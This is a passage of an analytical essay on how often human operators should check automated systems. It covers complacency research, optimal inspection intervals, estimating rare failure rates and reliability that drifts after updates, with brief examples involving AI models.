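Here, eutactic (optimal) monitoring alone causes the detection rate to fall as automation becomes more reliable, although the fall looks like growing complacency. The number of misses still drops sharply because so few failures occur.

Detection scores are also a poor way to find complacent operators. If an instructor staged ten failures of the 1,000-hour machine, a eutactic operator, who looked every 3.2 hours, would miss all ten about 18 percent of the time. A complacent operator who looked half as often would catch 8 percent of failures instead of 16. The instructor would need about 110 failures to have an 80 percent chance of identifying the complacent operator with a 5 percent risk of wrongly accusing the eutactic one, and the machine would take more than twelve years to produce that many. Recording how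 often each operator looks would distinguish them in a few days.

A perfect score doesn't prove good monitoring either. An operator who checked the machine every half-hour would catch every failure in time, but the checks and the remaining losses would together cost 2.05 an hour, more than three times the minimum of 0.63.

### When a late catch is worthless

The examiner's test is a little unfair because it has a deadline, while the 3.2-hour interval assumes damage that grows steadily until someone notices. If the deadline is real, the best policy is different.

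Suppose the machine cools batches of a chemical. An operator who notices a cooling failure within d hours can save the batch. After that the batch is ruined, at a fixed loss M, and someone finds the ruined batch and repairs the machine. When T is longer than d, the operator misses a share 1 − d/T of the failures, so

cost per hour = c/T + λM × (1 − d/T) = λM + (c − λMd)/T

The interval T appears only in the last term. If c is less than λMd, that term is negative, and shortening T lowers the cost until T reaches d. Checking more often than that only adds cost, because the operator already catches every failure in time. If c is greater than λMd, the term is positive and the cost falls as T grows, so the operator should never look. The best policy is therefore to look either every d hours or not at all.

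A look can save a batch only if the cooling failed within the last d hours. The chance of that is λd and the saving is M, so any look made at least d hours after the previous one is worth λMd. Each added look is therefore worth the same until looks are d hours apart, and more frequent looks add nothing. When damage grows steadily, however, each added look is worth less than the one before, which is why the square-root formula gives an intermediate interval.

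In the next table, a batch is worth 3,000 times as much as one look at the instrument, and the operator has half an hour to save it.

| Average hours between failures | Value of a look, λMd (a look costs 1) | Best policy | Failures caught (percent) | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | Look every half-hour | 100 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | Look every half-hour | 100 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | Never look | 0 | 0.3 |
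| 100,000 | 0.015 | Never look | 0 | 0.03 |

An operator who ignores the 10,000-hour machine catches none of its failures but is still eutactic. An observer could not tell this operator from one who had forgotten the machine. If a batch were worth 30,000 looks instead of 3,000, ignoring the machine would be badly complacent.

The optimal policy switches from looking regularly to never looking when failures are more than 1,500 hours apart. Near that threshold, the two policies cost almost the same. For a machine that fails once in 1,400 hours, never looking costs only 7 percent more than looking every half-hour, so it would be harsh to fault an operator for either choice.

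### Gauges that usually correct themselves

One of the main targets of Moray's objection was *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh presented this study as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people took part in two experiments on a computer flight simulation. They steered with a joystick, managed the fuel, and supervised an automatic system that monitored four gauges.

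The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues describes what appears to be the first experiment. A pointer moved away from the centre of its gauge sixteen times in every ten-minute block, at unpredictable moments. Usually the automation lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key before the pointer reset itself.

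Twenty-four people worked through twelve such blocks. For half of the people, the automation corrected a constant number of the 16 faults in each block, either 14 (87.5 percent) or 9 (56.25 percent). For the other half, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

People monitored much worse when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. The variable group soon caught more than 80 percent of the automation's failures, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. The gap was present early and grew. In the last two blocks, the experimenters switched the automation off, so all sixteen faults needed a response, but they did not restore the gauges to the participants' normal duties. The constant group improved but still did not catch up with the variable group. In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch and caught nearly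 all the failures, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

The researchers observed participants' eyes only informally and saw no major difference in scanning. They also did not calculate how often participants should have looked. By Moray and Inagaki's argument, participants could therefore have had low detection rates even if they looked at the right rate.

We can check this with the all-or-nothing rule because the task has a ten-second deadline. A participant who looks every ten seconds finds a fault about once in 30 looks if a ten-minute block has two uncorrected faults, and about once in nine if it has seven. If the participant thinks a look is 5 percent as bad as a miss, the eutactic policy is to look every ten seconds at the less reliable automation and ignore the more reliable one. The experimenters didn't tell participants how bad a miss was. During training they asked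 for equal attention to all three tasks, but once the gauges were automatic they told participants to focus on the other two. Someone who took this literally had a reason to neglect the gauges.

But this defence does not fit the results. Among people whose automation had constant reliability, those with seven failures to catch in each block did no better than those with two. The group with variable reliability did better than both, although it averaged four and a half failures per block. If that group was right to watch closely during its reliable blocks, the people with seven failures per block should have watched at least as closely. Assuming that detections reflect how often people looked, at least one group was not monitoring optimally, unless changing reliability itself gives people a reason to look more.

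Performance on the other two tasks helps show whether the constant group looked too little or the variable group too much, which detection rates cannot show. The groups did not differ significantly in steering or fuel management, which suggests the constant group could have caught more failures with little loss on those tasks. However, with twelve people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

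The second experiment supports neither side. When people have nothing else to look at, they give up almost nothing by checking the gauges, so an optimal observer would watch the gauges all the time.

### An optimum for the same task

Bagheri and Jamieson supplied both missing measurements. They had repeated the first experiment with 24 people and an eye tracker. Those with constant, highly reliable automation again caught the fewest failures, and they looked at the gauges significantly less often than everyone else. Unlike in the original experiment, people with constant, less reliable automation did about as well as those with variable automation.

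To judge these looking rates, Bagheri and Jamieson built a model of the whole task. They assumed that people look at one display at a time, for about a second, so looks at the three displays add up to at most one a second. For each display, a curve gives the share of the task that a person gets wrong at a given looking rate. This is the share of automation failures missed for the gauges, the share of time the aircraft spends outside its target area for steering, and the share of time the tanks are outside their limits for fuel. Each share falls from 1 when the person never looks to 0 when the person looks every second.

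They estimated the curves in a pilot study, in which people looked at a display in time with a metronome. Then they found the looking rates that minimise the sum of the three costs.

| Display | Seconds between looks, 87.5 percent reliable | Seconds between looks, 56.25 percent reliable | Share of looks (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauges | 4.3 | 4.4 | 23 |
| Steering | 1.5 | 1.5 | 65 |
| Fuel | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12 |

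The best interval for the gauges is well below the ten-second deadline. In this model, the only drawback of looking at one display is not looking at another, so the optimal observer spends every available second looking. Real participants also had to look at the keyboard, so Bagheri and Jamieson treated these rates as a reference point rather than a goal people could reach.

### Why reliability drops out

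The automation leaves two failures per block for a person to catch at one level of reliability and seven at the other, yet the optimum barely changes. Under the square-root law, a person with two failures to catch should look about half as often as one with seven, since √(2/7) ≈ 0.53.

The first of two reasons for the difference is the deadline. If a failure must be noticed within d seconds, a person who looks every T seconds catches a share d/T of the failures, whatever the failure rate. To catch 90 percent of them, the person must look equally often whether there are two failures or two hundred. Under the square-root law there is no deadline, and an unnoticed failure keeps doing damage.

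The other reason is that Bagheri and Jamieson measured missed failures as a share of all failures. Missing both of two failures counts as much as missing all seven of seven, so each failure of the more reliable automation has 3.5 times the weight. In the all-or-nothing rule, this makes M inversely proportional to λ. The value of a look, λMd, then stays the same however reliable the automation becomes.

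Scoring by shares makes sense in a laboratory where all three tasks are equally important, but less in a power station, where a missed failure does the same harm however many others there are. If every missed failure carried the same penalty in Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the penalty for completely neglecting the more reliable automation would be 0.29 instead of 1, and the optimal observer would look at the gauges somewhat less often. Part of what the model counts as neglect among people with reliable automation would then be correct behavior.

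### Too few looks, then more

By the model's standard, people with constant, highly reliable automation checked the gauges too rarely. Their monitoring was significantly worse than optimal, while the variable groups' was not. Three of the four groups also fell short of the optimum for the task as a whole, mainly because people looked too little at the steering display and too much at the fuel display.

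The neglect did not last. Monitoring cost for the people with highly reliable automation rose over the first three blocks and then began to fall. By the eighth block, they were monitoring about as efficiently as everyone else. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which researchers expect to develop during long exposure to reliable automation.

This inference is weak. Moray's definition depends on how often a person looks, not on whether the rate falls over time, and by the model's standard these people looked too little for more than an hour. They are more accurately described as complacent and then less so. Even the improvement is uncertain, since the change in overall cost across blocks was not statistically significant (p = 0.09) and each group had only six people.

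The model is also approximate. It assumes that people look at regular intervals, but they would probably check the fuel more often as it nears a limit, as in Carbonell's model. Bagheri and Jamieson tested the fitted curves on only a small sample, and they left out the effect of people's own control actions, which make a display worth checking again soon afterwards.

These people's detection rates stayed significantly below those of the other groups even after their looking rates had recovered. This may partly reflect chance, because with two failures per block each person had few opportunities to show an improvement. They may also have looked at the gauges without noticing the readings, which an eye tracker cannot rule out.

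### Parasuraman and Manzey's reply

In 2010 Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey reviewed the debate in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They conceded that complacency requires a comparison, and defined a person as complacent if they monitor an automated system less often than some standard or optimal rate and the system's performance visibly suffers as a result.

Parasuraman and Manzey's definition differs from Moray's in two ways. An operator who never looks and happens to have no failures is complacent under Moray's definition but not under theirs. Their standard could also be a written procedure or the behaviour of another group rather than an optimum, and using another group again raises the problem that the group may also be wrong.

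Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. These claims do not distinguish complacency from eutactic (optimal) monitoring. When tasks compete, each look at the automated one takes time from the others, so an optimal operator would also look less. Even an expert with years of practice will keep missing failures if the optimal interval between looks is long. Their emphasis on attention is a stronger point against Moray's approach. If people can look at a gauge without taking it in, someone may look at the optimal rate and still monitor badly, and would be classed as eutactic under a model that counts looks.

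Evidence that people check too little by a stated standard is therefore more useful than detection rates. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey looked for such evidence in a study of 24 people who ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft cabin. An automatic aid diagnosed faults, and the researchers recorded how much information participants called up to verify its diagnoses. Participants checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. Participants who had met wrong diagnoses during training checked more.

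The participants fell short of full verification, but that is a stricter standard than optimal checking. Suppose an aid is wrong once in 50 diagnoses, and following a wrong diagnosis costs 20 times as much as verifying one. On average, verifying a diagnosis would then save only 0.4 times what it costs, so a eutactic (optimal) operator would skip it. The experiment shows that people trusted the aid more than a careful procedure would allow, but we would need to know the costs to call this complacency in Moray's sense.

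The standard matters just as much in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019). Ninety-six people watched several automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They spread their attention fairly equally over the three. If the displays had equally many events and an unnoticed failure did steadily growing damage, the square-root law would give a different division:

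| Reliability of the display (percent) | Optimal share of looks (percent) | Equal share (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 47 | 33 |
| 85 | 33 | 33 |
| 95 | 19 | 33 |

By this standard, the participants were complacent about the worst display and sceptical about the best. The mistake would matter little, since looking equally at all the displays raises the total loss by only about 12 percent. Under Bagheri and Jamieson's scoring by shares, looking equally at three otherwise similar displays would be optimal.

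The participants also failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Any sampling model would predict a difference in this direction because, of the two errors, only a false alarm prompts the operator to look.

Moray and Inagaki are right that the detection rates reported in 1993 could not prove complacency. The eye movements recorded in Toronto are better evidence for it, because people with reliable automation looked less than was optimal under the model and less than other people doing the same task. The size of their shortfall depends on whether we measure it by the share of failures missed or by the number.

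Operators who look too little may not be to blame. Moray and Inagaki wrote that so-called complacent behaviour may be "the fault of poor systems design", a passage that the aviation consultancy Aerossurance cites in *Complacency*. In the gauge task, for example, Bagheri and Jamieson point out that a person who looked at the gauges at the optimal rate would catch almost every fault even without automation. The automation therefore saves people some key presses but hardly any looks. It also removes most of the events that reward looking, and Bagheri and Jamieson cite an argument by Jerison and Wing (1963) that detecting signals keeps people looking.

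Less reliable automation might lead to better monitoring because it would reward people for looking more often, but it would also leave them more failures to catch. If people catch 30 percent of the two failures that the more reliable system leaves in each block, they miss 1.4 on average. With the less reliable system, which leaves seven, they would have to catch 80 percent to miss as few.

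## Failure rates the operator cannot know

The optimal interval for checking a machine that fails silently depends on its failure rate, λ. A modeller can assume a value for λ, but an operator has to estimate it, usually from their own experience with the machine or from published figures. Both sources are weakest for the machines that fail least often.

### What 300 quiet hours show

Suppose an operator has run a machine for 300 hours and found it working at every check. A machine that failed once in 100 hours on average would run for 300 hours without a failure only about 5 percent of the time (e^(−3) = 0.05). At 95 percent confidence, the operator can therefore rule out failure rates above one in 100 hours. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after n hours or trials without an event is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of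 adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report a series of operations without a death.

A record of 300 hours without a failure sets no lower limit on the failure rate, since a machine that fails once in a century would also have run that long without trouble. The record is consistent with a failure once in 100 hours and with one in 100,000 hours, but with the costs in the earlier example, the best interval is one hour at the higher rate and 32 hours at the lower.

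Showing that a machine fails no more than once in 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours without a failure, or about four months. Showing that it fails no more than once in 100,000 hours takes 34 years. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of such software, because it would require far too much testing. For one failure in a billion hours, a target used in aviation for failures that would bring down an aircraft, the test would take 342,000 years, or one year on 342,000 identical aircraft.

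The rule also assumes that the quiet hours are independent and resemble the hours to come. An operator may learn little about failures in a storm from 300 hours of calm weather. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyzes the case where an assessor doubts that test runs are independent. Under some starting beliefs, each further success makes a cautious assessor less confident, presumably because a long run of successes could mean that the tests were much alike.

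Silent failures add a circularity, because the operator can count them only by looking. A look shows whether the machine has failed since the previous look, but not when. *An Estimation Method Using Periodic Inspection of Indicators* (2016) estimates failure rates from data of this kind. If a share f of the looks find a failure and looks are T hours apart, the estimate is

λ = −ln(1 − f) / T

If an operator already checks often, checking even more often adds almost no information about the failure rate λ. For a machine that fails once in 1,000 hours, checking every 3.2 hours gives 99.8 percent as much information about λ as watching continuously, while checking every 3,000 hours gives 16 percent. Never checking is sometimes the best policy when detecting a failure late is worthless, but an operator who follows it learns nothing about λ and could go on trusting a machine that failed in its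 first week.

Faults that clear up by themselves are even harder to count. In the 1993 gauge experiment, the pointers reset themselves, so participants who caught a third of the automation's failures observed a failure rate that was a third of the true rate.

### How far the starting assumption drives the estimate

Bayesian statistics combines the record with what the operator believed beforehand. The simplest version treats the starting belief as an imaginary record of a failures in b hours. After x real failures in t real hours,

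estimate of λ = (a + x) / (b + t)

This is the average of the failure rates the operator considers possible, each weighted by its probability. The operator needs only this average to use the square-root formula, because the expected damage is proportional to λ. The table shows five operators who have each seen 300 quiet hours.

| Starting belief | Imaginary record | Estimate after 300 quiet hours | Best interval (hours) |
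|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in 100 hours | 1 failure in 100 hours | One in 400 hours | 2.0 |
| One in 1,000 hours, held weakly | 0.1 failures in 100 hours | One in 4,000 hours | 6.3 |
| One in 1,000 hours | 1 failure in 1,000 hours | One in 1,300 hours | 3.6 |
| One in 1,000 hours, held strongly | 10 failures in 10,000 hours | One in 1,030 hours | 3.2 |
| One in 10,000 hours | 1 failure in 10,000 hours | One in 10,300 hours | 10.1 |

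The same evidence leads to intervals from 2 to 10 hours. Even the middle three operators, who began with the same estimate, have intervals that differ by a factor of two. A single failure at the end of the 300 hours would change their estimates much more than the hours without one did. The operator with the weak belief would go from estimating one failure in 4,000 hours to estimating one in 364.

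A neutral starting belief does not solve the problem. In an example from *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002), radiologists had given a new contrast agent to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The 95 percent upper limit on the risk can range from almost zero to 1.8 percent, depending on which standard neutral belief the analyst picks. Before any data, those beliefs also give even odds that the agent harms more than half of all patients. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15 percent of patients. An analyst who starts from that figure and assigns a 5 percent chance to a risk above 0.75 percent ends with an average estimate of 0.022 percent and an upper limit of 0.11 percent.

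To be safe, an operator might use the rule of three's upper limit as λ. But *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that pessimism accumulates when several such limits are combined. Suppose an operator watches forty machines for 300 hours and none fails. Adding the forty separate upper limits gives one failure on the panel every 2.5 hours, whereas applying the rule once to the whole panel gives at most one every 100 hours.

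A pessimistic estimate of a failure rate can also mislead. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a disorder that affects about one child in 250,000. The screening programme had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. Winkler and colleagues calculate a 1.8 percent chance that she had the disorder using the rule of three's high estimate of the false-positive rate, and a 5.3 percent chance using their own estimate. An operator who assumed the worst about an alarm's false-alarm rate would likewise be too quick to dismiss the alarm.

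### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose the operator believes that λ is k times its true value. The square-root formula then gives an interval √k times too short. Looks cost √k times as much as they should, and unnoticed failures cost 1/√k as much. Since the two costs are equal at the best interval, the total is multiplied by

(√k + 1/√k) / 2

Underestimating λ by a factor of k gives the same total as overestimating it by a factor of k, with the two parts exchanged. That total is 1.06 times the minimum for k = 2, 1.25 times for k = 4, 1.7 times for k = 10 and about 5 times for k = 100.

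How wrong an estimate is likely to be depends on how many failures it rests on.

| Failures seen | True rate as a multiple of the estimate (95 percent range) | Cost factor at the worse end | Time needed, one failure in 1,000 hours | Time needed, one in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 3.2 | 6 weeks | 11 years |
| 3 | 0.21 to 2.9 | 1.33 | 4 months | 34 years |
| 10 | 0.48 to 1.8 | 1.07 | 14 months | 114 years |
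| 30 | 0.67 to 1.4 | 1.02 | 3.4 years | 342 years |

After ten failures, an operator can estimate λ well enough that the remaining error does almost no harm, but nobody will see ten failures of a machine that breaks down once in 100,000 hours. Small mistakes about λ have little effect, but operators make large ones about the machines that fail least often. Even these may waste little money, because such machines cost so little to monitor. However, an operator who misjudges λ by a factor of 100 will look ten times too often or ten times too seldom, and an instructor who counts looks will notice.

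In other models, too much trust causes a larger loss than too much suspicion. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a person who checks an AI system's drafts for errors, with the same chance of finding a remaining error in each further minute. If the person thinks the drafts are ten times more reliable than they are, the loss is up to 6.7 times the average time it takes to find an error, compared with 1.4 times if they think the drafts are ten times less reliable. The ideal checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, so the suspicious person wastes a few minutes, while the trusting one lets through ten times as many errors.

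A wrong estimate of the failure rate can do even more harm under the all-or-nothing rule. An operator who mistakes the 100-hour cooling system in the earlier example for a 10,000-hour one stops checking it and loses 30 an hour instead of 2.

### Schedules that need no failure rate

Mathematicians have worked out *minimax* inspection schedules for an operator who knows nothing about λ. These schedules minimize the greatest possible expected cost. *Inspection and Replacement Models for Reliability and Maintenance* (Chipoyera, 2017) cites Derman's 1961 work on the case where the distribution of lifetimes is completely unknown.

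A simple version covers an eight-hour shift, after which someone inspects the machine anyway. The worst moment for a failure is just after a look. If the machine fails just after look k − 1, the operator pays for k looks and for damage over the whole interval until look k:

cost = c × k + D × (length of interval k)

The operator minimises the worst case by making this cost the same for every interval, so each interval must be shorter than the one before by c/D, which is 18 seconds in the example. The best such schedule has 56 looks. The first comes after about 17 minutes, and the last comes 19 seconds after the one before it.

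The minimax operator's total cost is at most about 57 per shift. An operator who looks every 3.2 hours could lose more than 600 if the machine failed just after a look. But a machine with a mean time to failure of 1,000 hours fails in about one shift in 125, and in all the others the minimax operator spends 56 on looks. The operator who looks every 3.2 hours has an average cost of about 5 per shift, including failures.

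In *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, Keller (1974) later simplified the calculation of these schedules by treating frequent checks as a continuous rate of checking. He also gave a minimax solution for an unknown failure probability. *Inspection schedules when the lifetime distribution of a single-unit system is completely unknown* (Leung, 2001) extends his method to checks that take time or sometimes miss a failure. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* treats the problem as a game between an opponent who chooses when the event happens and an inspector who makes a fixed number of checks at random times in a fixed period. An opponent who knew the schedule could time every failure to go undetected for a full interval. Random timing limits the average delay to about half an interval. Most operators need less protection than this, because a machine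 does not time its failures to avoid detection.

The other way to avoid such extreme schedules is to know something about the lifetimes. Beichelt (1981), in *Minimax inspection strategies for single unit systems*, covers both no information and partial information about them. Kander and Raviv (1974), in *Maintenance when Failure Distribution of Equipment is Only Partially Known*, assume one known percentile of the lifetimes and a failure rate that rises with age. The percentile might be that 90 percent of such machines survive their first 100 hours. Showing this at 95 percent confidence takes 29 machines that all run for 100 hours without failing. A pump manufacturer can easily run that test, but the operator of a one-off control system cannot.

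### What people conclude from few failures

Real operators seldom do these calculations. They form an impression of how reliable a machine is, and psychologists have studied similar impressions in gambling experiments.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half of the students read the odds, and the other half pressed buttons to draw outcomes as often as they liked before choosing. In one problem, one option paid 4 points with a probability of 80 percent and otherwise nothing, and the other paid 3 points for certain. Of those who read the odds, 36 percent chose the risky option, compared with 88 percent of those who sampled. Across the problems, the samplers stopped after a median of 15 draws, and 78 percent of them had seen the rare outcome less often than its probability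 implied.

Small samples of rare events are skewed in this way for operators too. If a machine fails on average once every 1,000 hours, no 300-hour record of it can show the true rate. Of many operators who each run such a machine for 300 hours, 74 percent will see no failure, so the machine will look perfect to them. Those who see one failure will record a rate more than three times the true one.

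Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, report that choices from description and from experience differ systematically across this literature. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference comes from skewed sampling. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people give rare events too little weight even after accounting for skewed sampling. If so, telling operators the true failure rate would correct a sampling error, but they might still give that rate too little weight. The evidence also comes from events much more common than the failures of good equipment. Hertwig and colleagues counted any probability up to 20 percent as rare. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports an experiment in which people underweighted rare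 outcomes less when the outcomes were also extreme, so an operator might give more weight to a possible explosion than to a possible nuisance.

Studies of automation often find the opposite error. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect it to be perfect and its errors stand out. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people rely on automation more as it gets more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants.

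Both errors could come from the same way of learning. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed experiments in which students classified ships with help from an automated adviser. After each case the students saw whether the adviser had been right and estimated its reliability. Their estimates moved towards the true figure but lagged behind it, and the most recent cases strongly affected them.

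Suppose an operator updates an estimate of the failure rate by giving the latest case a weight of 10 percent, and the automation fails once in 1,000 cases. Just after a failure the estimate is about 10 percent, a hundred times the true rate. After 44 correct cases it falls below the true rate and stays there until the next failure, about 950 cases later. Automation that fails once in ten cases in a laboratory has nearly always failed recently, but automation on a well-run plant almost never has, so an operator there who learns in this way would usually think the equipment safer than it is.

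### Borrowing a published figure

An operator without enough experience to estimate a failure rate can use a published one. A published rate is usually based on many more cases, but it describes one kind of failure in one set of cases.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on one try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question.

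An operator deciding how often to check such a model could take its failure rate to be 3 percent or 14 percent. If a job goes wrong 14 percent of the time and the operator plans for 3 percent, k is 4.7, and under the square-root formula the cost is about a third higher than necessary. Part of the difference between the two rates arises because a job can depend on several answers. Four independent answers that are each right 97 percent of the time are all right only 89 percent of the time, so the operator has to know how many answers the job needs.

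The questions are also unlike most people's work. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A model may do better than its score if it only reads invoices, or worse if its work is harder.

To find out, the operator has to audit the model on that work, and the rule of three applies again. In Lijo's worked example, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is that low, the operator would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

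### A standard the participant could not compute

In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses λ, but participants usually don't know it. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports an experiment in which the automation was 65 or 90 percent reliable, and participants learned only that it was "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable" but not perfect. Those descriptions are too vague for calculating a checking interval. In two of Strickland and colleagues' three experiments, participants started with no figure.

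Experience during the session only partly makes up for this. Participants in the 1993 experiment with the more reliable automation faced two failures every ten minutes. Someone who caught a third of them would have seen one every 15 minutes and needed two and a half hours to see ten, longer than the whole experiment. Comparing that person's looking rate with an optimum calculated from the true λ tests how well they guessed the failure rate as well as how well they monitored.

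Real operators do not know the failure rate either, which is a good reason to hide it in a study of how people learn. But an operator who does not know the rate should not be judged against the optimum for one who does. Bagheri and Jamieson's standard mostly avoids this problem because the optimal rate of looking hardly depended on reliability. Participants did not need to know λ, though they did need to know how the model scored them.

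An experimenter can also tell the operator the failure rate. Lijo did this with an AI model that checked drafts of financial briefs and knew what checks and errors cost. When told the true error rate, the model checked more as the rate rose, switching abruptly from little checking to full checking near the break-even point. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none. The study tested one AI model, so it isn't direct evidence about people. But an observer who saw only the missed errors might call the model complacent, even though the experimenter had given it a false error rate.

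When the failure rate must stay hidden, it is fairer to compare participants with an ideal operator who has seen only what they have seen. This gives a range of acceptable checking intervals instead of a single one. For the operator who has gone 300 hours without a failure, the starting beliefs in the table support intervals from 2 to 10 hours. An instructor could still fault someone who checked once a week, because that interval is best for a machine that fails once in 2.8 million hours, and 300 hours of experience cannot justify believing that failures are so rare.

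## Reliability that changes over time

An operator can rely on a machine's known failure rate only while that rate stays the same. If the operator can predict a change, the earlier formulas need only a small adjustment. Otherwise the operator has to infer the change from the failures themselves, which can take months if the machine rarely fails.

### How failure rates move

Engineers often describe a machine's life with a bathtub-shaped curve. The failure rate is high at first, while manufacturing faults come to light, then low and steady for a long time, and finally rises as parts wear out. In 1978 Stan Nowlan and Howard Heap, engineers at United Airlines, described six patterns, including the bathtub, which was not the dominant one according to Reliamag's *The Six Failure Patterns*. *Failure probability curves* (Zabawski, 2018) lists the other five as wear-out, fatigue, initial break-in,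 random failure and infant mortality (failures that are most common at the start). According to WBDG, an online guide for building engineers, Nowlan and Heap concluded that a maintenance policy based only on a maximum age would have little or no effect on the failure rate. Checking a machine more often just because it is old may therefore be unnecessary, while a newly installed or overhauled machine may need more frequent checks.

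Software does not wear out, but its reliability can change because people keep modifying it. *Introduction*, Google's account of how its engineers keep its services running, attributes roughly 70 percent of outages to changes in a live system. Reliability can also change with a machine's surroundings. Strickland and colleagues mention that weather affects the reliability of systems that help air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

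### Change that the operator can foresee

Keller's method in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* in effect applies the square-root formula afresh at every moment. If the failure rate at time t is λ(t), the best number of looks per hour is

n(t) = √(λ(t)D / 2c)

Suppose a pump's failure rate rises ninefold as it wears, while the costs stay at 1 per look and 200 per hour of unnoticed failure.

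| Failure rate per hour | Looks per hour | Hours between looks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (new) | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 0.004 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 0.009 (worn) | 0.95 | 1.1 |

The operator should check the worn pump three times as often as the new one. If the failure rate rises linearly and repairs do not make the pump any younger, this schedule costs 1.37 an hour on average. Keeping the new pump's interval throughout would cost 1.90, but checking every 1.4 hours, the best interval for the average failure rate, would cost only 1.41. For gradual wear, knowing the average failure rate is more important than following its rise exactly.

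Keller's formula is approximate because it assumes that looks are frequent. The procedure in Barlow and Proschan's book, which Nakagawa sets out in *Inspection Policies*, finds the exact times of successive looks. Suppose the operator delays one look by a minute. Any failure since the previous look then goes unnoticed for a minute longer. In return, this look will catch a failure that happens during that minute, which would otherwise have cost a whole further interval of damage and one more look. On the best schedule the two effects balance, so

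next interval = (chance of failure in the last interval) / (failure density now) − c/D

The failure density is the chance per hour that a new part will fail at this age. The chance of failure in the last interval is also calculated for a new part. The operator guesses the time of the first look and calculates the later times from it. The first look was too late if the intervals begin to grow, and too early if an interval comes out negative.

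Nakagawa applies this to a part whose failure rate rises in proportion to its age, assuming that a check costs as much as ten hours of undetected failure. The first check comes after 206 hours, the next three follow at intervals of 102, 85 and 75 hours, and by the fourteenth the interval has fallen to 47 hours. Keller's formula gives 178 hours for the first check and is within nine hours of the exact time for the fourteenth.

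The difference in cost is smaller still in Kaio and Osaki's *Inspection Policies* (1988), which compared schedules for another wearing part. The exact schedule cost 95.1 per failure and a schedule of Keller's type cost 95.5. Kaio and Osaki recommended the Keller-type method because it is simpler and works for any pattern of failures. The exact procedure assumes a pattern like wear, so it does not suit equipment whose faults mostly appear early. For such equipment, Keller's formula gives frequent checks at first and fewer later.

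### An update that nobody mentions

Suppose a software update multiplies the failure rate by 25 without the operator knowing. The machine that failed once in 1,000 hours now fails once in 40. The operator still checks every 3.2 hours, five times the new best interval of 38 minutes. This costs 8.2 an hour, 2.6 times the new minimum of 3.2.

The first failure after the update comes after 40 hours on average, by which time the operator has lost about 200 more than necessary. With a more reliable machine, the unnecessary loss per hour is smaller but continues for much longer. If the machine used to fail once in 100,000 hours and the update makes it fail once in 4,000, the first failure comes after an average of five and a half months. By then the unnecessary loss is about 2,000.

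One failure is also weak evidence that the machine has become less reliable, because the old machine sometimes failed too. An operator with a long record may take much longer to revise their estimate. Suppose the record shows 10 failures in 10,000 hours, and the operator gives every hour equal weight. After 400 hours with the updated machine and ten more failures, the estimate is one failure in 520 hours. The estimate would take more than a year to reach even half the true rate of one failure in 40 hours.

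Checking more often helps a great deal with errors that nobody sees unless they check at the right moment, such as wrong figures in documents that have already gone out. Suppose an automatic system handles 200 jobs a day with an error rate of 0.2 percent, and a person checks four of them. An update then raises the error rate to 5 percent, or ten wrong jobs a day. The person would find an error every five days on average, by which time about 50 jobs would have gone wrong. Someone who checked twenty jobs a day would find one every day on average. The system's good record justified checking only four jobs a day, but checking so few delays the discovery that the system has become less reliable.

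An AI model that runs on another company's servers can change without its users being told. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of silent failures in AI systems, describes how developers using GPT-4 in March 2023 found that it followed instructions differently and wrote code in a different style, although nobody had announced an update. No automatic alarm had gone off, and they noticed the change through reports on a developer forum about a week after it began. According to the paper, failures of this kind usually take between a day and several weeks to detect.

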